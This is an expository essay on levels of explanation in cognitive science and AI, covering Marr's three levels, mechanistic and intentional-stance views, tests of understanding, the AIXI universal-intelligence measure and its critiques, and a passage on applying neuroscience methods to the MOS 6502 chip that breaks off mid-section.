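# What counts as understanding intelligence: levels of explanation in cognitive science and AI

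## Levels of explanation and four tests of understanding

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a level of explanation is one way of describing a system that processes information. For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic, follows a particular procedure with digits, and is a piece of silicon with currents running through it. All three descriptions are true, but researchers disagree about which of them, alone or combined, amounts to understanding the system. The disagreement matters in practice for brains and artificial neural networks because nobody wrote down in advance the procedures they follow.

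Much of the debate still uses the levels of explanation proposed by David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The structure of feathers and the different shapes of wings begin to make sense only after a student learns from aerodynamics how a wing produces lift.

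Physiologists had learned to record from single neurons by the early 1940s, and some of what they found in the 1950s and 1960s looked like explanations. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to a small dark disc moving to and fro, and a frog turns and snaps at such a disc. In 1972 Barlow argued that describing what single cells do and how they influence one another would be enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, recounts how Marr shared the excitement about single-cell findings and then lost it. Marr's own theory of 1969 treated the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, as a memory in which each of 15 million cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, it gave little help to anyone trying to program a mechanical arm. Marr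 made the same point about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. A physiologist who found one still wouldn't know why it exists or how a brain could build it out of other cells.

### Three levels and a cash register

Marr worked out the levels with Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying the fly's visual system. Poggio later recalled that they started by distinguishing behaviour, algorithms, and cells and circuits, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) lists four levels, separating the mechanisms that an algorithm relies on from the hardware. The 1982 version has three, which Marr introduced with the example of a supermarket cash register.

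The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem for it. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules that a shop's charges should follow. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing (the property of zero). The total should not change with the order in which the goods reach the cashier (commutativity), or if the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately (associativity). Someone who buys an item and returns it should pay nothing overall (the existence of inverses).

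Marr slightly overstated the case when he called it a theorem that the rules define addition, because other operations also obey them. Suppose a register compares two prices in binary, digit by digit, and writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they agree. This operation obeys all the rules (ringing up an item a second time serves as the refund), but it would give a total of zero for two items at three pence each. For prices in whole pence, adding the rule that a one-penny item raises any bill by one penny is enough to define addition. The error doesn't undermine Marr's method, because whether the register computes the right function still depends on what shoppers and shopkeepers need, which people can debate without examining the machine's workings.

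The algorithmic level covers the representations a system uses and the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. For Marr, a representation is a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes powers of ten easy to recognize and powers of two hard, while binary does the reverse. The steps depend on the representation. In decimal, adding 5 to 37 means adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1 to get 42. In binary, adding 101 to 100101 takes two carries and gives 101010, the same number.

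The implementational level covers the parts that carry out the algorithm, such as gears in an old cash register or transistors in a newer one. A child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may be following the same algorithm as either machine.

### Levels of analysis and levels of size

The word "level" suggests a scale from large to small, and biologists use it that way for many purposes. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) uses the eye as an example. The eye turns light into signals in the optic nerve. It contains a retina, the retina contains rod cells, and the rod cells contain a light-sensitive molecule called rhodopsin. Each item is a component of the one before it, so each is smaller.

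In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) call Marr's levels levels of analysis, meaning different questions about one mechanism. Addition is something a cash register computes, not one of its parts like the drawer. An investigator can ask the same three questions about the whole register, one circuit inside it, or a retina: what it computes, by what steps, and with what parts.

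Bechtel and Shagrir also observe that most commentators keep only half of the computational level, the "what", and drop the "why". Their example is a network in the brainstem that helps to aim the eyes. It receives signals for how fast the eye should turn and produces signals for where the eye should point. To get from one to the other it has to integrate, that is, to add up velocity over time:

new position = old position + ∫ velocity dt

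An eye that turns at 100 degrees a second for a tenth of a second ends up 10 degrees further round. An eye's position is the integral of its velocity, which is why integration is the right function for the network. A network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would send the eye to the wrong place. This explanation depends on a fact about eyes that recordings from the network's cells alone would not supply. Researchers already knew this fact, which helped them find out what the network does.

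### Multiple realisation

The child and the cash register are an example of what philosophers call multiple realisation, in which different algorithms can carry out the same function and different parts can carry out the same algorithm. Marr also gave the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It played tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm, which never loses.

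A description at one level therefore constrains the level below without fixing it. Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Someone who learns that a machine adds can rule out every procedure that gives wrong sums, but can't tell whether it uses decimal carrying, binary carrying or counting on beads. The lower level also constrains the one above, because some algorithms suit some materials badly. Marr noted that connections in a brain outnumber cells by about ten thousand to one, because nerve fibres are easy to grow and can run in three dimensions. Conventional circuits of the time had about as many connections as switching elements, and their wires lay more or less flat, so engineers often designed them to do in sequence what a brain could do in parallel.

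Loose coupling between levels makes it hard to infer an algorithm from behaviour, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Marr and Poggio published one algorithm in 1976 for how the brain gets depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, and another in 1979 based on the same computational theory. Different algorithms may fail in different ways when information runs short, so experiments on human perception could help distinguish the two. The experiments persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does not use the first algorithm but uses something roughly like the second. Artificial networks allow a stricter comparison, called causal abstraction, because investigators can reach every part of them. Causal abstraction holds when interventions on a simple algorithm match the corresponding interventions on the network. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of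 a system, such as removing or overwriting it, to see what depends on it.

### Where the explanation lies

Marr thought all three levels were necessary but gave priority to the computational level. He argued that cells and circuits are easier to observe, but that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. An investigator who understands the problem will therefore recognise the algorithm sooner than one who starts with the hardware. Marr also criticised the artificial intelligence research of his day, which often treated a working program as a theory of its task. The only way to find out whether such a program could handle a particular case was frequently to run it.

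Rational analysis, a later programme, took this priority further by asking what the best possible solution to a task would be. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, objects that such theories are too flexible, because when people don't behave as predicted, the theorist can revise the assumptions about their goals or environment until the behaviour comes out as optimal. The objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to theories of optimal behaviour than to Marr, who aimed to find the function that the visual system actually computes.

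The new mechanists, a group of philosophers, hold that explaining a thing means showing how its parts produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon, in terms many of them accept, as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. The organisation matters because a heap of cash register parts weighs as much as the assembled register but cannot add. Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, holds that a theory of explanation must distinguish explanation from prediction, control and mere description, and must specify when a proposed explanation fails.

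William Bechtel, another mechanist, sees no conflict between mechanistic explanation and Marr's levels. In his paper with Shagrir, the computational level specifies what the mechanism has to do, and the implementational level identifies its parts. The algorithmic level describes how the parts are organised, and quite different materials can share the same organisation. Their example comes from gene regulation, where biologists often find two components that each inhibit the other. Models show that under a wide range of conditions this arrangement works as a switch, whatever the two components are. The switch needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Without such design principles, investigators would have to simulate every mechanism from scratch, and could then explain its behaviour only by pointing to the simulation.

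Love would start from the algorithmic level and build outwards. For example, psychologists argued for decades about whether people learn categories by storing individual examples and comparing new cases with them, or by storing an average, or prototype. Models of both kinds fit people's choices well. Mack, Preston and Love then tested which model's internal changes could be better predicted from brain scans, and the stored-example model did better. Data from the implementational level thus settled, at least for one classic task, a question that behavioural data had left open. Love draws a stronger conclusion, that methods of this kind blur Marr's distinctions and may make them unnecessary. That does not quite follow, since psychologists had to write down the two algorithms before anyone could use scans to choose between them.

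Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, cared less about a system's internal workings. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do what would serve those goals given those beliefs. A person playing against a chess computer may know nothing about its program or circuits and still anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and plays well. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals, in the only sense that matters, if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

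Dennett's argument draws on multiple realisation. Suppose Martians could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would foresee each movement of the fingers and vocal cords as the broker ordered shares, but they would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The standard worry about this view is that its test is too easy to pass. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. An observer could predict the machine's behaviour by treating it as intelligent, but would be badly wrong about how it works.

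### Networks, weights and training

The debate about artificial networks needs a few facts about how they work. A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it, and when the excitation is strong enough the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse to the cells it connects to. Experience changes the strength of the synapses. An artificial neural network borrows this scheme in simplified form, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe. Its units have links between them, each link has a number called a weight, and each unit's value, its activation, depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it:

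activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The function f is a simple rule, such as "keep a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero". Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −3. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the activation is 0. Weights ordinarily stay the same after training, while activations change with every input.

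Engineers choose the architecture, meaning which units feed which, and an objective, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They do not choose the weights, which usually start as random numbers. The learning algorithm, usually backpropagation, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, makes the change and moves on to further examples. A large language model learns this way to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a text. Such models can have billions or trillions of weights, and developers routinely train them on trillions of tokens. On Marr's scheme, the weights and units belong to the implementational level, and what procedure they carry out is a separate question. Griffiths and colleagues also apply the scheme to language models, placing symbolic systems such as logic and grammar at the computational level.

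In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the best way to understand a neural network is through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow this code and engineers can adapt it to new problems. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog.

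They attribute the gap to compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and any small set leaves out a great deal that matters. Most of what a good image recogniser contains comes from the world, which is full of particulars, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Researchers had shrunk networks for a standard image test to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but even these networks were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

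This argument conflicts with one of Marr's. Marr compared a nervous system to a gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without following each particle. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If so, a few summary variables may leave out what makes the system work. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find a useful intermediate language, and they do not claim to have proved that trained networks are beyond understanding. Their own proposal is also limited. Someone who knows the training recipe can produce another network that recognises cats, but cannot tell from the recipe why the first one mistook a particular dog for a cat.

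### Four tests

Part of the disagreement comes from what people want an explanation for. Four tests make the different demands explicit.

| Test | An account of a system passes if |
|---|---|
| Prediction | it gives correctly, in advance, what the system will do in conditions not used to build the account |
| Control | it identifies which change to the system or its input will produce a chosen effect without unwanted ones |
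| Replacement | someone can repair a part, or rebuild it from the account alone, and the system still works |
| Transfer | it also holds for other systems that do the same thing |

The prediction test has the widest support. Dennett's strategy succeeds only if it predicts well, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a domain relate, which makes prediction possible. They argue that people need the concept because they constantly have to decide whom to trust. A pilot who has done well in calm weather is useful, but one who understands flying should also cope with conditions that never came up in training, so the test has to include new conditions. Queloz and Beckmann also warn that an AI system trained only for predictive accuracy will tend towards "opaque understanding", which is great predictive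 power in a form too complex for people to read.

Mechanists demand that an explanation allow control. The blog post *When Mechanistic Models Explain Part 1* (2010) summarises Craver's view using Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens. The model reproduced well what observers saw in the sky, but nobody could use it to send a spacecraft to the outer planets. Love makes a similar point by imagining a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment. Doctors could scan patients with depression and teachers could scan their pupils, but the data alone would not suggest a treatment or a better lesson. The clause about unwanted effects also matters, because almost anyone can change what a machine does by breaking it.

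The replacement test comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components by the methods they use on cells. They collect many working radios of the same kind, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal silences the music, and traces it to a long metal rod that slides in and out and has no other connection to the set. The biologists name this rod the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory discovers a graphite object that some radios need instead, and later someone finds a switch that determines which of the two is required. The biologists end up with a full catalogue of parts, connections and effects of removal. They can use it to replace a component that has visibly burnt out, but it is of little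 use if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same as a tuned one and has the same connections. A trained repairman could fix the set. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. An engineer's diagram gives the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, in symbols that every engineer reads the same way.

In Marr's stricter version of the idea, people who really understood how vision detects edges should be able to program a computer to do it. But rebuilding a system doesn't prove that someone understands it. An engineer can copy every weight of a trained network to another machine, and the copy will run perfectly even if nobody knows how it works.

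The transfer test helps to close the loophole, since a list of one network's weights is true only of that network and its copies. The demand that an explanation apply to other systems follows from multiple realisation. The theory of addition passes because it holds for every cash register, while a wiring diagram holds only for one model. Bechtel and Shagrir's design principles pass for the same reason, as does a training recipe that works for many networks.

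A tide table can pass one test of understanding and fail others. Suppose a harbour master who knows no astronomy records the time and height of every high water for several years. The records show that high waters come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart and that the highest ones return roughly every two weeks. The harbour master can use these regularities to print a table for next year that ships can rely on. The table passes the prediction test on ordinary days but fails when a storm pushes the sea above its usual height. Nobody could use it to work out what would happen if the town dredged the channel or built a barrier, or to design a working model of the harbour. It would also be wrong elsewhere along the coast, where high water arrives at a different hour. It doesn't explain why there are tides. Newton's theory of gravity explains them by the pull of the moon and the sun, but a captain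 who had only the theory could not work out the depth of water at the quay, which also depends on the shape of the coast and the seabed.

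## A formula for intelligence in general: AIXI

Most accounts at Marr's computational level describe one task, such as adding up a bill or aiming an eye. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to describe the problem that every intelligent system solves. They drew on definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. The formula places no conditions on how the agent works inside, so it applies to a person, a fly or a chess program.

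### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and wins a dollar if the guess was right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. An agent's score adds up its results in all environments:

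Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
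- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on one fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Because Legg and Hutter cap total reward, they don't have to decide how much an agent should value later rewards. The usual method discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead it is useful to plan, and some task always requires planning further.

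The weights express Occam's razor numerically. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but 58 for k = 5. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards this preference on average. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program therefore halves the environment's weight.

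Suppose there were only two environments, with K values of 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 0.125 and about 0.00098. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0.

A: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.00098 × 0.1 ≈ 0.113

B: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.00098 × 1.0 ≈ 0.063

A wins, although B has the higher unweighted average. But K depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for the second environment, that environment could take 3 bits and the first 10. A would then score about 0.013 and B about 0.125, so B would win.

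### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It repeats four steps.

1. Give every environment in E its starting weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the environment gave to everything observed so far. Environments that ruled out what happened drop to zero.
3. For each available action, use the weighted environments to work out every possible future and its probability, assuming the best choice at each later step.
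4. Take the action with the highest expected total reward, receive the next observation and start again.

Suppose only two environments matter in the coin game. In one the coins are fair, and in the other each lands heads nine times out of ten. If the biased version takes five more bits to describe, it starts with 1/32 of the fair version's weight. Two heads come up 25% of the time with fair coins and 81% of the time with biased ones, so each round with two heads multiplies the biased version's relative weight by 3.24. After two such rounds in a row, AIXI still guesses one head. After a third, the biased version slightly outweighs the fair one, and AIXI switches to guessing two.

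The third step matters more when actions have delayed effects. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a much larger one by sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb.

AIXI is one idealised way to pursue reward in unknown environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes another, in which the agent predicts the total reward that will follow an action without first modelling the environment.

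### An approximation that runs

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case and the number of possible futures grows too quickly to check them all. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to derive a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that this is not straightforward.

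Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the agent MC-AIXI, which replaces both halves of the procedure with approximations that need less computation. It considers only predictors that use a limited stretch of recent history, at most 96 bits in the experiments, rather than all computable environments, and it favours simpler predictors. Before each move, it samples a limited number of futures, from 250 to 25,000 depending on the game, rather than considering every one, and searches further along the promising ones.

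With enough experience and search, MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play in eight small games. It needed about 2,500 turns to master a maze with cheese in it, 500,000 for tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and 5 million for a three-card version of poker. It also played a version of Pacman in which it could sense only nearby walls, food in range and ghosts in a direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

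The results show that the theory can guide engineering, but the engineers had to supply a lot themselves. They set the length of history and the planning distance separately for each game, and added random moves during learning because planning its own exploration would have taken the agent too much computation. The choice of search method could also greatly affect the score. In one game, the agent can hear which of two doors hides a tiger only while it is sitting down, but must stand up before opening a door. It averaged 3.97 points a turn with the full search and −0.97 with a simpler search that built no tree of possible futures. The two methods did equally well in three of the other games. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

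### The choice of reference machine

More computing power would not remove the dependence on the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by no more than that program's length. For pure prediction, this adds only a limited number of errors. The effect on intelligence scores is not limited in this way, because K appears in the exponent of each weight, and a seven-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of 128.

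Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow a foolish rule, such as always doing nothing. For any computable rule of behaviour, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward after the first disobedience. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program, and AIXI could give it 99% of the total weight. AIXI would then expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. If it is actually in the normal environment, it never finds out, because the two environments look the same until it disobeys.

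An AIXI of this kind can do worse than chance. If the rule predicts one bit in three correctly, AIXI will stick to it, while an agent that guesses at random gets half the bits right. Leike and Hutter showed that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and that any computable rule, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's scale. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

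Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory rule that excludes them. One proposal is to require short translation programs to and from a standard machine. However, the bad machine in the example above can run the standard machine's programs with only seven extra bits, and the proposal doesn't settle which machine should be the standard.

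Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine, but it must sometimes try actions it expects to be disastrous.

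Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit to a system like Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list. They openly accept this, because they do not care how an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, even if it uses a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof, where a program that stores enough of AIXI's first moves can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score.

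François Chollet, an AI researcher, would give the table almost no credit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can buy any amount of it with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

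to the score, which is an average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution is missing from both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training examples. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first will usually be the more intelligent.

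The two definitions overlap more than this suggests, because an agent that learns slowly also loses reward in Legg and Hutter's environments. They differ on what a system may know at the start and which tasks count. Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He notes that people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that tests for AI should use tasks that matter to humans.

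Chollet's alternative has some of the same problems as the original. It also measures program length on a fixed reference machine, and someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth. His ARC benchmark uses coloured-grid puzzles that assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

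### Adding limits on time and memory

AIXI is the best possible rule of behaviour, even counting rules that no machine could follow. Three related approaches bring this ideal closer to real systems.

Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed around 1990, starts with a particular goal and environment. The researcher makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, works out the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Unlike AIXI, rational analysis gives testable predictions about people, but it still doesn't identify the procedure the mind uses.

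Bounded optimality takes the best program, rather than the best behaviour, as its standard. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better in the same environment, counting whatever is lost while the machine computes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, showed that researchers can construct such programs for some classes of machine, and suggested that AI could be defined as the study of bounded-optimal programs.

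Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed resource-rational analysis, which applies the same idea to human minds. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes by recalling past trips, and each recollection points to the better route 70% of the time. The better route saves 10 minutes. One recollection saves 7 minutes on average, and a majority vote of three saves 7.8. If each recollection takes half a minute, one is better, with a net saving of 6.5 minutes against 6.3 for three. If each takes a quarter of a minute, three are better, with 7.1 against 6.8. More recollections would always be better under a theory that ignored the time they take. Because resource-rational analysis counts that time, it favours a particular algorithm and predicts how the algorithm should change under time pressure.

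Legg and Hutter think resource limits have no place in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but an explanation of how the rat solves problems would have to take its brain size into account, since that rules out many algorithms. Resource limits do give theorists more assumptions to adjust, so Love's complaint about flexible theories applies here too unless researchers measure those limits independently.

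### What the score predicts

Universal intelligence does best on the transfer test, because the same definition covers any system that receives observations and acts. It does poorly on the control and replacement tests, because a low score does not show what to change inside an agent, and the builders of MC-AIXI had to find their own algorithms.

The score also predicts very little about performance on any particular task. An agent that fails completely in an environment of K bits loses at most 2^(−K) points there, which is less than a thousandth of a point for a 10-bit environment. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe on the reference machine, an agent could lose every game and its score would hardly change. Legg and Hutter see this as a strength, since it puts Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that learns which actions have earned rewards.

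The theory's results on the limits of learning are firmer. AIXI's error on each next observation and reward is the squared difference between the probability it assigns and the true one. Over AIXI's whole lifetime, the expected sum of these errors cannot exceed K(μ) × ln 2, or about 7 for a 10-bit environment. The bound covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so it doesn't protect AIXI from the empty threat. Nobody can calculate K for a real environment, so the bound is an ideal and can't be used to forecast an agent's error.

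*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence and states that its use of the score is "not literal". The report points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, the trained model, being more specialised, may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to overtake it only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

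## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

AIXI specifies ideal behaviour and leaves out the mechanism. Much of neuroscience starts with the mechanism. Researchers map cells, record from them and damage them, hoping to work up to an explanation. It is hard to check how well this works, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. Jonas describes the problem as circular in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*: researchers can't test their methods of analysis without the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful without tested methods.

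*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tried the methods on a machine that engineers do understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip, or a close relative of it, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari game console. Jonas and Kording got the idea from Lazebnik's radio, but they wanted something closer to a nervous system in complexity.

### What engineers know about the chip

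The 6502 fetches instructions from memory one at a time. A circuit called the decoder turns each instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include registers, which hold one byte (eight binary digits) each, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. When the instruction is an addition, the decoder's signals make the arithmetic logic unit add two numbers and store the result, which a later instruction may copy to memory.

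Each part consists of smaller ones. An adder for whole bytes contains one-bit adders, one for each column of digits. A one-bit adder receives two digits and a carry from the column to its right, and follows two rules:

sum digit = 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0

Logic gates carry out these rules. A NAND gate, for example, gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors, switches in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between the other two.

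This account passes all four tests. A programmer can predict what a new program will do, and can change one instruction to get a different result. An engineer can build a replacement adder in several ways. Registers, decoders and adders also appear in other processors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of the account a neuroscientist's methods would recover.

### A complete map and a working simulation

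A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the circuits, partly with software and partly by hand, to produce a complete list of 3,510 transistors and their connections, equivalent to a connectome. The group used this list to build a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each without a player, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

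The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of noise-free data a second, and the experimenters could alter any part. No neuroscientist has data this good about a brain. Building the simulator required the wiring map and knowledge of how a single transistor behaves, but someone could run it without knowing that the chip contains an adder.

Jonas and Kording looked for structure in the wiring around three of the chip's registers, using an algorithm that groups components by their connections and the distances between them. One group contained transistors that hold a digit from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups do differ in function, but a biologist would probably call them cell types, even though the chip has only one physical type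 of transistor. The groups also don't show what the registers are for.

### Recordings that resemble a brain's

Neuroscientists often measure a neuron's tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of their tuning curves had a single peak. None of the five transistors shown in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game, which would change both the screen and the chip's activity.

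They next examined 64 transistors together. Most pairs had little or no correlation, yet the number of transistors that switched on at the same moment went outside the range expected by chance if they worked independently. Groups of neurons also show weak correlations between pairs and strong ones overall, and researchers often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. The chip produced very similar statistics from much simpler interactions.

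Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave signals like local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many neighbouring neurons. Different patches had different rhythms, and signal strength varied with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists take a power law like this as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry little information about it.

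Granger causality is a statistical method for inferring which regions influence which. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if the past of both regions predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results. But it also found a link between two independent parts of the decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall. Prediction can mislead because a third region may drive both X and Y and reach X first. Someone without the engineers' account of the chip could not have told the right links from the wrong ones.

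The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns, because that number gave the most readable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the clock that synchronises the chip, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but they don't show what the chip does with the data it reads, and Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they already had the list of known signals.

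### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Neuroscientists generally trust damage more than recordings, because damage can show that a part makes a difference. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They found that 1,565 of these lesions had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

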